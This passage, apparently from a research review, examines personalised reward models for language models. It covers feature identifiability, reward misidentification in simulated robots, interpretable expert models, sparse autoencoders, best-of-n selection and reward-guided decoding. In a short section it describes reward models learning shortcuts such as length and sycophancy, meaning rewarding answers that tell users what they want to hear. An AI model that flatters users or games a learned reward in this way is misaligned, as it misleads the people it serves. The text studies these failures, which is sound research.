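A developer can measure the effect of length alone only if the data include pairs that separate length from other qualities. Longer answers usually contain more detail. Suppose that in every pair the longer answer is also more detailed, by the same amount. A person who cares only about length would then make the same choices as one who cares only about detail or one who cares equally about both. This problem remains even if the developer knows the true features. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) proves that unlimited comparisons determine the weights on known features if and only if the differences within the compared pairs span the whole feature space.

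These three explanations, unlike mixed features, make different predictions about other answers. If somebody pads an answer with repetition until it is one unit longer, a model that rewards length gives the padded version a 73% chance of being preferred to the original, while a model that rewards detail gives it 50%. Test comparisons drawn from the same source as the training data contain no such pairs, so both models get the same accuracy.

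Real qualities are rarely perfectly correlated, but a high correlation is nearly as bad. By a standard approximation, if the differences in two features have correlation ρ, estimating either weight to a given precision takes 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many comparisons as it would with uncorrelated features. That is about 5 times as many at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times as many at 0.99. A newcomer who supplies ten comparisons can't make up for this. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the related point that gaps in the data limit what can be learned, because comparisons show the relative value only of items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

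Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used simulated robots to demonstrate this problem. They had written the true reward, so they could check whether a reward model had learned it. For each of three tasks, they trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons, then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards.

| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
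|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour moving the spoon further in that direction instead of bringing it closer to the mouth. Moving in that direction does bring the spoon closer until it reaches the mouth, but the learned reward kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the head. A reward model can therefore be 98% accurate on new comparisons and still have learned the wrong reason. The experiment involved one simulated preference per task and no text, so it doesn't show how often language reward models make such mistakes.

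### When the model of choice is wrong

The arguments so far are based on the assumption that people add up weighted features. If they don't, the best-fitting weights can be misleading even when the developer knows which features matter.

A person might like short and long answers but not medium-length ones. If length is the model's only feature, its best weight for this person is about zero, because they prefer the longer answer about as often as the shorter one. The developer would conclude that they don't care about length. An ideal-point model can even put their ideal at the length they like least. If they compare a 200-word answer equally often with 100-word and 300-word ones, and prefer the 200-word answer least, maximum likelihood with the squared-distance formula used earlier puts their ideal at exactly 200 words. Both models could represent this taste with an extra feature, such as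 the distance from 200 words, but training will produce one only if enough users in the training data have tastes that require it.

In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee, without recording who made which choice. A model that assumed a single judge learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither person enjoys. They found the same pattern when they adapted a language model to two simulated judges, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones. The model produced many medium-length sentences. When a single simulated judge liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both.

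A personalised reward model can distinguish between people because its training data include rater IDs, but one person's preferences can also vary by setting. Suppose someone's ideal answer is 100 words at work and 300 at home, and they spend half their time in each place. The ideal-point formula gives a 100-word answer a 73% chance of beating a 200-word one at work and a 5% chance at home. Overall, this person picks the 200-word answer over the 100-word one 61% of the time and, by symmetry, over a 300-word one equally often. Without information about the setting, a model predicts these choices most accurately by always picking the 200-word answer, even though this person's ideal length is never 200 words.

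People may also judge different pairs by different qualities. Bower and Balzano cite an experiment in which people judged which of two legislative districts had the more compact shape. District A beat B 100% of the time, B beat C 67% of the time, and A beat C only 70% of the time. No single set of scores can produce these figures under the Bradley–Terry model. Since B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as it beats B. Bower and Balzano suggest that people compare two items only on the features that stand out, or on all the features if none stand out.

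Selective attention can hide a preference completely. Suppose a person values length and formality equally but considers only whichever differs more between two answers. If the answers in every pair differ by 3 units in length and 1 in formality, the person's choices depend on length alone. A standard model with weights of 1 for length and 0 for formality then predicts those choices as well as possible, even though its weights wrongly imply that the person is indifferent to formality. A choice between two answers of equal length but different formality would reveal the preference. Bower and Balzano's model can allow for selective attention, but the developer has to specify in advance which features people attend to in each pair.

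### Assumptions and data that would help

The axes become easier to find if each person cares about only a few qualities. In the example with two people, the original features, length and formality, require one non-zero weight per person, while their sum and difference require two. A developer who looks for the sparsest weights would therefore choose the original features. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that this strategy can recover the true features, up to their order and scale, given unlimited data from unlimited tasks (here, people).

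Their theorem also requires people to vary enough in which features they care about. For each feature, the people who ignore it must between them care about all the others. This condition fails if everyone who cares about formality also cares about length. The model could then replace formality with formality plus any amount of length, without more non-zero weights. *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (Abdolali and Gillis, 2020) gives a similar condition for weights that sum to one, as LoRe's do. With three features, it requires that at least three people completely ignore each one.

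Lachapelle and colleagues tested their method on images of simple shapes, using artificial tasks that each depended on a few properties of the image. The method recovered those properties well at some strengths of the sparsity penalty, even when the properties were strongly correlated. But they warn that accuracy on held-out data can't show which strength is right, because different features can fit equally well. It is also unclear whether people's tastes depend on only a few qualities. The simulated users in Attributes cared about two of seven, which would suit the method, but Barreto and colleagues' simulated raters liked or disliked all 13 features.

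Ratings can supply some of the information that comparisons leave out. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study a model that predicts both the average reward of an answer and how much that reward varies. Comparisons alone do not determine the level or scale of these numbers. Fang and colleagues prove that two yes-or-no ratings, called anchors, determine both. The anchors could be whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If the thresholds for these are 0 and 1, an answer that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has an average reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

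However, anchors of this kind fix only the scale of the overall reward. They do not identify the individual features behind it, because mixing those features leaves the overall reward unchanged. If people also rated a named quality, such as how formal each answer was, the developer could find the combination of learned features that best matches those ratings. That combination would represent formality in the model, but the developer would still need a person's choices to determine whether formality matters to that person.

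Carefully designed pairs of answers can help separate the effects of qualities that usually occur together, such as length and detail. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) treats the features as known and chooses comparisons that estimate one user's weights efficiently. Tien and colleagues recommend broader data and questions chosen to separate real causes from things that merely accompany them. PReF already chooses questions based on how uncertain the user's weights are, but this separates length from detail only if its learned features do. Otherwise, someone has to write answers that differ in length but match in detail. This is difficult because the easiest way to lengthen an answer without adding detail is to repeat things, and people may dislike the repetition rather than the length.

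## Attempts to find and test the real reasons

With simulated raters, researchers can check whether a reward model has found the reasons behind the raters' choices, because they wrote those reasons themselves. Barreto and colleagues knew the 13 features their simulated raters used to judge answers, but they report only how well their model predicted the raters' choices. They could also have tested whether the model's 32 learned features contain the 13 true ones.

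To do this, an experimenter would take pairs of answers to new prompts and compute how much the two answers in each pair differ on every true and learned feature. Linear regression would then predict each true difference from the 32 learned differences. R², the share of the variation that the regression explains, is 1 if a weighted sum of the learned differences reproduces the true difference exactly, and 0 if no weighted sum helps predict it. The experimenter would also look for one-to-one matches by pairing each true feature with the learned feature that correlates with it most strongly.

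A model can do well on the regression and badly on the matching. Suppose length and formality vary equally and independently, and the model has learned their sum and their difference as features. The regression recovers length perfectly, with an R² of 1, but length has a correlation of only 0.71 with either feature. Half of each feature's variance comes from formality, so "length" would be an inaccurate label for either one.

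Accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. With the assumptions used earlier for the pooled model, a model that captures a share R² of the variation in a rater's true score gaps predicts that rater's choices with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{R^2}}{\pi}$$

The reward-feature model's best accuracy, 79%, corresponds to an R² of 0.62. The model could reach that accuracy by learning eight of the 13 features perfectly and missing the other five, or by learning all 13 imperfectly. If it missed five, its weights would contain no information about five of each rater's tastes, probably including those that depend on meaning, such as liking synonyms or antonyms.

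The refitted pooled model stayed at 63%, but this is only indirect evidence that training with rater IDs found the right features. The pooled model's refit had far more weights to estimate from the same ten comparisons. Both models' refits also used the same very small step size (0.00001) and about 384 updates per user. A step size that suits one set of features may hardly change the weights on another, and weights that barely changed would also have left the pooled model at 63%. Regressing the 13 true features on the pooled model's 1,024 numbers would show whether it had the right information. If those numbers predict the true features as well as the 32 learned features do, it had the information and the refit failed to use it.

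### Features with names

A developer can avoid the problem of interpreting learned features by naming the features in advance. Go, Korbak and colleagues introduced an early version of this idea, called compositional preference models. In these models, as Barreto and colleagues describe them, a language model grades each answer on a list of qualities, using a prewritten prompt for each, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades.

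Every weight in such a model has a readable name, but the name can be misleading. The language model's grade for one quality may partly reflect another, for example if it gives longer answers higher marks for helpfulness. Weights can also mislead when a quality is missing from the list. If the list includes length but not formality, and the two have a correlation of 0.5, someone who cares only about formality will get a weight on length roughly half as large as their true weight on formality, because length is the closest available measure. Barreto and colleagues chose features that software can compute exactly, such as the number of adverbs, partly because grades from a language model are less clear-cut.

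### Features found by sparsity

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for nameable features without listing them in advance. These networks convert a language model's internal numbers into a much longer set of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Researchers interpret a feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active and asking a language model what they have in common. Movva, Milli and colleagues applied the technique to preference data in *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026).

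Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, compare that method with their own, which learns readable parts while it learns to predict preferences. Their model contains several small reward models, called experts, and a router that reads the prompt and decides how much each expert counts:

$$r(x, y) = \pi_1(x)\, r_1(x, y) + \dots + \pi_K(x)\, r_K(x, y)$$

The router's weights π are positive and sum to one. Wang and colleagues found that the routers in existing models of this type used all the experts almost equally, and that the experts behaved almost identically. They therefore added three penalties to the training loss. One pushes the router to rely on few experts for each prompt, another keeps all the experts in use across prompts, and the third penalises correlation between the experts' score gaps.

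The table gives results for 20 experts trained on a sample from a large mixed collection of preference data. To measure how well a label fits, the researchers had a language model judge whether each of 200 test prompts matched an expert's label, then correlated those judgements with the router's weights. The last column shows how much more accurate an expert was than the average expert on the prompts where the router gave it the most weight. For the autoencoder methods, learned features take the place of experts.

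| Model | Accuracy | Fit of labels (correlation) | Advantage where used most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 83.5% | – | – |
| Ordinary experts | 84.8% | 0.29 | 0.1 points |
| Sparse experts | 83.8% | 0.38 | 15.1 points |
| SARM (sparse autoencoder) | 75.7% | 0.09 | 2.5 points |
| Movva and colleagues' method | 60.4% | 0.21 | −9.1 points |

The sparse experts lose one point of accuracy compared with ordinary experts, and the autoencoder methods lose far more. But Wang and colleagues ran these rival methods themselves, and Movva and colleagues designed theirs to describe preference data, so its low accuracy as a reward model is not a fair measure of its descriptions. SARM's labels also fit poorly. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because its autoencoder learned its features separately from the preferences.

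Even the best labels, with a correlation of 0.38, account for only about 14% of the variation in the router's weights. One of the 20 experts, labelled as handling technical advice on software engineering, had a correlation of −0.19, so the router tended to use it less on prompts that matched its label. Five human annotators also rated a sample of experts from each model. They found the prompts grouped by the sparse experts significantly more coherent than those grouped by the other models, but did not find the labels significantly better.

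Wang and colleagues also tested whether the experts would recover known categories. They grouped 16 Reddit forums into academic, professional, cooking and fiction, then trained five experts on questions from those forums without giving the model the groups. For each expert, they looked at the 50 test questions on which the router relied on it most. With sparse experts, an average of 85% of these questions came from the expert's main category, compared with 61% with ordinary experts. The sparse experts covered all four categories. Overall accuracy was 70.2% with sparse experts and 72.9% with ordinary ones.

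However, this test identified what questions were about, not the qualities that make people prefer one answer to another. A typical label is "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". The router's only input is the prompt, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its weights do not show how an expert judges answers. SARM's features fit their labels less well, but they are closer to possible reasons for a preference because they describe answers. For example, one is labelled as giving a structured, step-by-step explanation.

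### Changing the model's parts

A causal test of a label has to change something and check whether the predicted effect follows. Wang and colleagues did this with a dataset in which the better of two answers depends on which quality the judge is asked to value, such as clarity or creativity. For each quality, they found the expert the router associated with it most strongly, then raised that expert's weight by hand. With all the weight on the chosen expert, the model corrected more than 60% of the choices it got wrong without that expert. Averaged over several weights, sparse experts corrected 4.2 points more than the best alternative.

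Choosing the expert by its association with the quality worked better than choosing one at random, so the associations are informative. But raising the weight of a random sparse expert also changed many choices. The experiment also tests how the model works, not why people make their choices. An expert could control the model's preference for creative answers even if the person it was fitted to chose those answers because they were short.

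The same paper treated each of seven qualities as a user. Personalising with 50 comparisons raised the sparse model's average accuracy by 26 points to 72.1%, and that of ordinary experts by 10 points to 53.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that experts with distinct roles are easier to recombine for new preferences.

A much simpler model could do as well, though. The single reward model averaged 45% on these qualities, but its errors were systematic. On creativity and originality, it picked the preferred answer only 18.5% of the time, so reversing its choices would be right 81.5% of the time. Keeping its predictions for scientific rigour and factual accuracy, and reversing them for the other five qualities, would give an average of 72.6%. This needs only one weight per person, positive or negative, and 50 comparisons are usually enough to find its sign. Ordinary experts cannot do this because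 they rank answers alike, and averaging them with positive weights cannot reverse a ranking they all share. Much of the sparse model's gain may therefore come from having experts that disagree, whatever their labels. With a larger underlying model, the sparse model reached 80.2% and selective reversal 75.3%, so in that case the experts did improve on reversal.

Developers may also see reasons in labelled weights where there are none. When Wang and colleagues adapted the model to a user who values innovativeness, the expert whose weight increased most was labelled as handling questions with "a factual error, logical fallacy, or absurd premise". They call such associations plausible, but one could easily think of an equally plausible link between innovativeness and many of the other experts.

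### Whether the same features come back

A feature that corresponds to a real reason should appear again when the developer repeats the training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how far this holds as the amount of data changes. They trained autoencoders on the internal numbers of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using between 5 and 50 million tokens (pieces of text). They then compared the features with those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. Two features counted as the same if they pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity above 0.7) both in the part of the autoencoder that detects the feature and in the part that rebuilds the original numbers from it.

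| Tokens used | Features matched, BatchTopK design | Features matched, ReLU design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

With 50 million tokens, both designs reconstructed the language model's numbers almost as well as the reference did, but more than half of their features had no close match in the reference. In one loosely matched pair, the smaller autoencoder's feature was about medical topics and the reference's was about mathematical expressions and code. More data did not reliably improve the labels, and in several settings the labels were better with less data, so a feature can have a good label even if it has no close match in the reference.

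Ghosh and colleagues also summarise earlier work in which researchers trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points. The autoencoders learned substantially different features that spanned similar spaces, which is what would happen if the data determined the space but not its axes. All of these experiments used general text, so the figures may not apply to features learned from preferences. A developer could check this by training a personalised reward model twice, matching the features, and comparing the weights that the two versions give to the same person.

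Readability also depends on settings that the researcher has to choose. In Wang and colleagues' test on Reddit questions, six combinations of settings included all three penalties and kept every expert in use. Across these six, the share of an expert's top questions that came from its main category ranged from 47% to 86%, while overall accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%. A researcher can see which combination works best when the categories are known, but real preferences have no known categories to check against, and accuracy is little help in choosing.

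### What people say they value

Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. PRISM participants rated how much various qualities of an answer mattered to them. An experimenter could fit a personalised reward model to each participant's choices, estimate how much each quality affects the reward the model assigns, and correlate those estimates with the ratings. No published study of personalised reward models appears to have done this. The ratings contain some information about choices, since the o3 language model predicted participants' choices better when its prompt included the ratings along with other personal details.

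*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) trained a model to select answers for PRISM participants, then simulated a change in some participants' preferences. Afterwards, the model's errors were largest for the people who cared most about helpfulness, factuality and fluency, with no such pattern for creativity or values. This suggests that the model had come to rely on the first three qualities, but the size of its errors after an artificial change is a very indirect measure of what it had learned about anyone.

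Checking fitted weights directly against stated importance would need careful interpretation, because weights fitted to about 20 comparisons are mostly noise. If only a fifth of the variation in fitted weights reflects real differences between people, their correlation with stated importance cannot exceed about 0.45, even if everyone describes their own tastes perfectly. The two can also disagree when both are right. Someone may care a great deal about fluency, but if every answer they compare is fluent, their choices contain no evidence of it.

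In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) collected reasons at the same time as choices. Their 36 participants compared mushrooms that varied in six features, such as colour, smell and weight. A third of them only chose the better mushroom. Another third also said which mushroom was better on each feature, and the rest did both and described which features mattered. The researchers treated any feature a person didn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. They then created extra training data by swapping the values of the irrelevant features between the two mushrooms and keeping the person's choice the same. If only colour matters, the other five features can be swapped in any combination, so one real comparison yields up to 31 artificial ones.

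Reward models trained on the most detailed answers became accurate with fewer comparisons, especially when few features mattered. Describing the relevant features did not take participants significantly longer than only making a choice, although groups of 12 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. But the participants were applying scoring rules the researchers had given them, so the experiment shows only that people can report reasons they have been told, which is easier than working out their own.

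Stated reasons can be wrong or incomplete. People who cannot say why they prefer an answer may give the reason that sounds best, such as accuracy, when they chose the answer because it agreed with them. Not mentioning a quality is also weak evidence that someone doesn't care about it, since a person booking a flight may not mention price because it seems too obvious. With Peng and colleagues' method, one such omission could create dozens of false comparisons. They also note that irrelevant features may be hard to swap in text, because changing how toxic an answer is means rewriting it.

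P-GenRM itself generates the criteria for each prompt, although they look like reasons a person has stated. Part of its training rewarded it for covering stated preferences, so its criteria will tend to agree with what people say about themselves, whether or not those statements explain their choices.

### Length, tone and flattery

Reward models often learn shortcuts, which are qualities that correlate with people's choices in the training data but are not what the developer wants to reward. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. If most of the chosen answers in the training data agree with the user, the model can learn to reward agreement, and it will then rank answers wrongly when the better one disagrees.

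Ye and colleagues change the training loss to discourage this. For a single shortcut such as length, the main part of the penalty for a comparison becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - \lambda K\big), \qquad K = e^{-d^2/\omega^2}$$

where d is the difference in length between the two answers, ω sets how quickly K falls as that difference grows, and λ is the strength of the correction. K is 1 if the answers are equally long and close to 0 if their lengths are very different. With λ = 1 and a reward gap of 1, the penalty is 0.69 for a pair of equal length and 0.31 for a pair of very different lengths. Training therefore puts more effort into pairs whose outcome length cannot explain. A second term penalises the squared correlation between reward and length. Ye and colleagues report that the method makes pooled reward models more accurate on preference data unlike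 their training data.

The method requires the developer to decide beforehand that length is a shortcut, which is harder to justify when the model is personal. Suppose Ana and Ben both tend to choose longer answers, Ana because they usually contain more detail and Ben because he enjoys a long read. Length is Ben's real reason, but for Ana it is a shortcut that will fail on padded answers. Penalising the correlation with length would improve Ana's model and damage Ben's, and their ordinary comparisons may not show which of them values length itself.

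Flattery is a clearer case of the same problem. If a user reliably chooses answers that agree with their opinions, a reward model that gives weight to agreement will predict those choices very well, whether the user values agreement or mistakes it for accuracy.

### Changing one quality at a time

An experimenter could tell Ana from Ben by padding an answer without adding detail, since only Ben should tend to prefer the longer version. Controlled changes like this give the strongest evidence about people's reasons, because the other kinds of evidence can all favour a model that gets those reasons wrong.

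| Evidence, from weakest to strongest | How a wrong reason could still pass | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible label | A language model can find a theme in many unrelated texts | Labels for sparse experts |
| Correlation with a known feature | The learned feature tracks detail, and detail goes with length | Recovery of Reddit question categories |
| Agreement with stated reasons | The person is mistaken in the same way as the model | Mushroom choices under assigned rules |
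| Correct prediction after a controlled change | The edit also changed something else | Robots trained on learned rewards, with simulated preferences |

No published study appears to have tested reward models fitted to individual people by making controlled changes to answers. One obstacle is that each person would have to make many judgements. Suppose Ana's model predicts a 73% chance that she will prefer a padded answer to the original, but she has no preference. An experimenter would need about 35 such pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level. Testing ten qualities this way would take 350 judgements from one person, many times more than most of these methods use to fit the model.

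Testing groups of people would be more practical. An experimenter could fit a model to each of several hundred people, then select the 50 whose models reward length most and the 50 whose models reward it least. If each person judged four pairs of answers that differ only in length, each group would make 200 choices. If the first group chose the longer answer 60% of the time and the second group 45%, the difference would be about three standard errors, assuming the choices were independent. A pooled reward model could not have predicted this difference, because it makes the same predictions for both groups.

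The edits would need checking, because a language model asked to lengthen an answer may also make it more formal or more cheerful. The experimenter could also have the model rewrite the original at its existing length, so that both versions show the effects of being rewritten. Separate judges could then assess whether the two versions differ in anything except length.

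## Whether better prediction gives people better answers

A reward model that rewards length as if it were detail can still be accurate on existing pairs of answers, but this flaw matters once a developer uses its scores to choose or shape new answers. If a chatbot writes 64 answers to one prompt, some may be long only because they are repetitive, and the reward model could give one of those the highest score.

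### From ranking pairs to picking one answer

Under simple assumptions, accuracy determines how much a person benefits from best-of-n. Suppose how much a person likes each candidate answer and the model's score for it are jointly normal, with correlation ρ. The model's accuracy on pairs of candidates is then ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, as for the simulated raters earlier, and the answer it picks is on average $\rho M_n$ standard deviations better than a random candidate. Here $M_n$ is the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for 2 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.16 for 40. Raising accuracy from 64% to 66%, which is typical of the larger gains on PRISM, raises ρ from 0.43 to 0.48. With 16 candidates, the average pick then improves from 0.75 to 0.85 standard deviations above a random candidate.

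This calculation requires the model's accuracy on the candidates. Published accuracies often come from pairs of answers written by different language models, which may differ more from each other than 16 candidates from a single model do, so a reward model could be 70% accurate on published pairs and little better than chance on the candidates. The calculation also assumes that the model's errors are no worse for high-scoring answers than for others. But an answer can get the highest score because the model overrates it, and a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one that the model badly overrates.

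Finding the best of several answers is also harder than ranking a pair. *RMGAP* (2026) gives reward models four candidates and counts a success only if the preferred one scores highest. A model with 75% accuracy on pairs would succeed about 42% of the time (0.75³) if its three comparisons were independent. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because all three comparisons use the same score for the preferred answer.

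### Simulated users and 40 candidates

Barreto and colleagues tested best-of-n with their 500 simulated held-out users, after 30 adaptation comparisons from each. The language models Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B each wrote 20 answers to every test prompt. The pooled model and the personalised model each picked one answer, and Barreto and colleagues used the user's true formula to determine which pick was better or whether the two tied. The personalised model won more often for every number of candidates, n, and its share of wins grew with n.

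The candidates came from different language models than the training answers, so the learned features carried over to new text. The judge was independent of both reward models. The result agrees with the calculation above if the earlier accuracies, 63% for the pooled model and 77% for the personalised one, also apply to the new answers.

| Candidates | Pooled model's pick | Personalised model's pick | Lead |
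|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 1.32 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.76 |

The figures are standard deviations above a random candidate. Wins increase partly because there are fewer draws. With two candidates, the models often pick the same answer, which counts as a draw, but they do so less often with 40. The share of wins among cases where the picks differed would be more informative.

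Real people would probably benefit less, because the 14-point difference in accuracy is much larger than most of those on human data.

### A study with human participants

Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to compare answers in a web app, although their chart of individual results covers only 25. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each judged 30 pairs of one-paragraph answers. PReF chose the first 15 pairs to learn the person's weights on features it had learned entirely from simulated raters. The other 15 were the test, and participants didn't know that the purpose had changed.

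Each test pair contained GPT-4o's ordinary reply and a personalised answer. To produce the personalised answer, GPT-4o revised the ordinary reply many times, each time aiming for a random pair of traits such as formal and humorous, and PReF picked the revision that best fitted the person's weights. The personalised answer won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 420 independent choices, which fits the large differences between participants. Some preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

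The participants preferred the revised answers, but this doesn't show that personalisation was the reason. A second draft may be better than a first draft for everyone, and most of the participants may have shared a taste for, for example, confident and engaging answers. A pooled model could then have picked equally popular revisions. The study did not include a control in which a pooled model, or a model using another participant's weights, chose a revision from the same set.

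Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a pooled model on simulated users. PReF's win rate against unpersonalised answers was higher than the pooled model's by around 10% on their expanded PRISM data and by more than 25% on Attributes. On PRISM, they also tried giving the language model the instructions participants had written for how an AI should behave. Those answers won 61.9% of the time, while PReF's won 76.7% after five comparisons. But a language model judged on the users' behalf both in these contests and in PReF's training data, which gave PReF an advantage it would not have with people.

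### Steering one word at a time

Best-of-n is slow because the language model has to write every candidate in full. Reward-guided decoding writes a single answer and uses the reward model at every step. The software takes the most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\log \pi(v) + \lambda\, r(v)$$

where π(v) is the language model's probability for token v, r(v) is the reward for the text so far with v added, and λ sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the language model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5 and "The" a probability of 0.3, and the rewards are 0.2 and 0.9. With λ = 1, the totals are −0.49 and −0.30, so the answer begins with "The".

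Most reward models are trained only on finished answers, so their scores for a fragment such as "The" may mean little. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether accurate reward models still steer well. Its measure, policy accuracy, is how often the answer a person chose from an existing pair gets the higher total when the steering formula's values are added up over all the tokens in each answer. The table gives results for new users on Reddit TL;DR, with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model.

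| Reward model | Accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Small separate network for each user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM (pooled, built to score fragments) | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| Language model without steering | – | 64.6% |

LoRe kept nearly all of its accuracy. Steering with any of the others ranked the answers worse than the language model's own probabilities did.

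Rezk and colleagues use Kendall's τ to compare the ranking of reward models by accuracy with their ranking by policy accuracy. τ is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Across three sizes of language model, it was between 0.08 and 0.31. If there are no ties, these values mean that the more accurate reward model also had the higher policy accuracy in 54% to 66% of pairs.

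These estimates are imprecise because only eight methods had both scores. If the two scores were unrelated, τ would have a standard error of about 0.29 with eight methods. Applying the formula to the methods' average scores gives 0.21 for the smallest language model and −0.14 for the other two. These differ from the published values, presumably because the published values count repeated runs separately. The results show that an accurate reward model can steer a language model badly, but they give little indication of how often this happens.

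The evidence from PRISM is even weaker. To save computing time, the main results use only one test pair for each of 139 people, which gives a margin of error of about eight points. VPL's policy accuracy was between 64% and 66%, and the pooled model's was 64.5%, so these results don't show which is better. The pooled model's ordinary accuracy was 77.9% on this small set but 64.5% on all the test pairs, where it still beat every personalised method.

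### Comparing answers with people's own writing

Policy accuracy still measures how well a formula ranks existing text. To evaluate newly generated text, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of researchers' papers. For each abstract, the preferred title is the author's own and the rejected one comes from a paper on a similar subject. The language model then writes a title, and ROUGE-1 measures its word overlap with the author's title. If a ten-word title shares four words with an eight-word original, precision is 40%, recall is 50%, and the ROUGE-1 score, which combines the two, is 44%.

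| Method, 7-billion-parameter language model | Accuracy on pairs | Overlap with the author's title |
|---|---|---|
| No steering or examples | – | 45.5% |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0% |
| LoRe, alternative training | 85.0% | 41.1% |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6% |
| Eight of the person's examples in the prompt | – | 47.4% |
| Eight examples chosen for similarity | – | 48.9% |

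The pooled model and LoRe differed by 19 points in accuracy, but this made no difference to the titles. Their overlap scores were also within 0.03 points of each other for all four sizes of language model. This suggests that both produced nearly the same titles, perhaps because their rewards were too weak to change many of the words. If so, the experiment was more a test of how strongly the rewards steered the language models than of the value of accuracy.

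The accuracy figures may not measure personal taste either. A model can often reject the wrong title because it doesn't fit the abstract, without using any information about the author. This may be why the pooled model does so well. Overlap with the author's own title is also an imperfect measure, since the author might prefer a generated one.

Rezk and colleagues also show why a reward model shouldn't judge answers that it helped to produce. The pooled model scored the title it had steered above the unsteered one 99.9% of the time, although steering had raised the overlap with the author's title by only half a point.

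They tested reward-guided decoding because they consider best-of-n too slow for personalised text, so their results don't show whether accuracy predicts success at choosing among finished answers. Steering can also work without a reward model that scores fragments. In their PRISM experiment with simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues used value augmented sampling, which trains a separate network to estimate from a fragment what reward the finished answer will get.

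### Pairs that differ in personal fit

*Personalized RewardBench* tries to make accuracy a better guide to whether people get better answers. It does this by removing differences in general quality from the test pairs. It uses 2,830 questions from an online forum, each with a rubric of what the asker wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer meant to follow the rubric and one meant to avoid it. Human annotators scored the rubric-following answers between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 for fit to the rubric, and the others between 1.4 and 1.5.

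The two kinds of answer were close in general quality, but the rejected answers scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. A simple classifier that used only measures of style, such as sentence length or the frequency of common words, could also identify the better answer 61% to 65% of the time. A reward model can therefore do better than chance without any information about the person.

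Gemini 3 Flash got the best score, 75.94%, on lifestyle questions, without any information about the person. The score therefore measures general judgement rather than skill at personalisation. With the rubric, Gemini's accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. Adding the person's past questions to the prompt generally made reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to first turn those questions into a predicted rubric recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the original score.

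The researchers then checked whether scores on their benchmark predict the quality of new answers. They used each of six non-personalised reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and to train that model by reinforcement learning. Another language model judged the results against the rubrics.

| Reward model | Accuracy in the three subject areas | Best of 16 | Reinforcement learning |
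|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 66–75% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 67–72% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 62–71% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 61–70% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63–67% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 49–59% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Without a reward model, the language model scored about 0.136. The most accurate reward model gave the best answers, but the least accurate gave the second best with both best-of-16 and reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between accuracy and later performance was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. On the PRISM and Chatbot Arena sets that Ryan and colleagues prepared, no correlation exceeded 0.14. But with six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and leaving out just one model, InternLM2 1.8B, would raise the best-of-16 correlation from 0.26 to 0.7.

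All six reward models improved the answers when used to choose among 16 candidates, but two made them worse when used for reinforcement learning. Training can push the language model towards text unlike any it would normally write, and these runs omitted the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Errors in the reward model can therefore harm the answers more in training than in a choice among 16 ordinary candidates.

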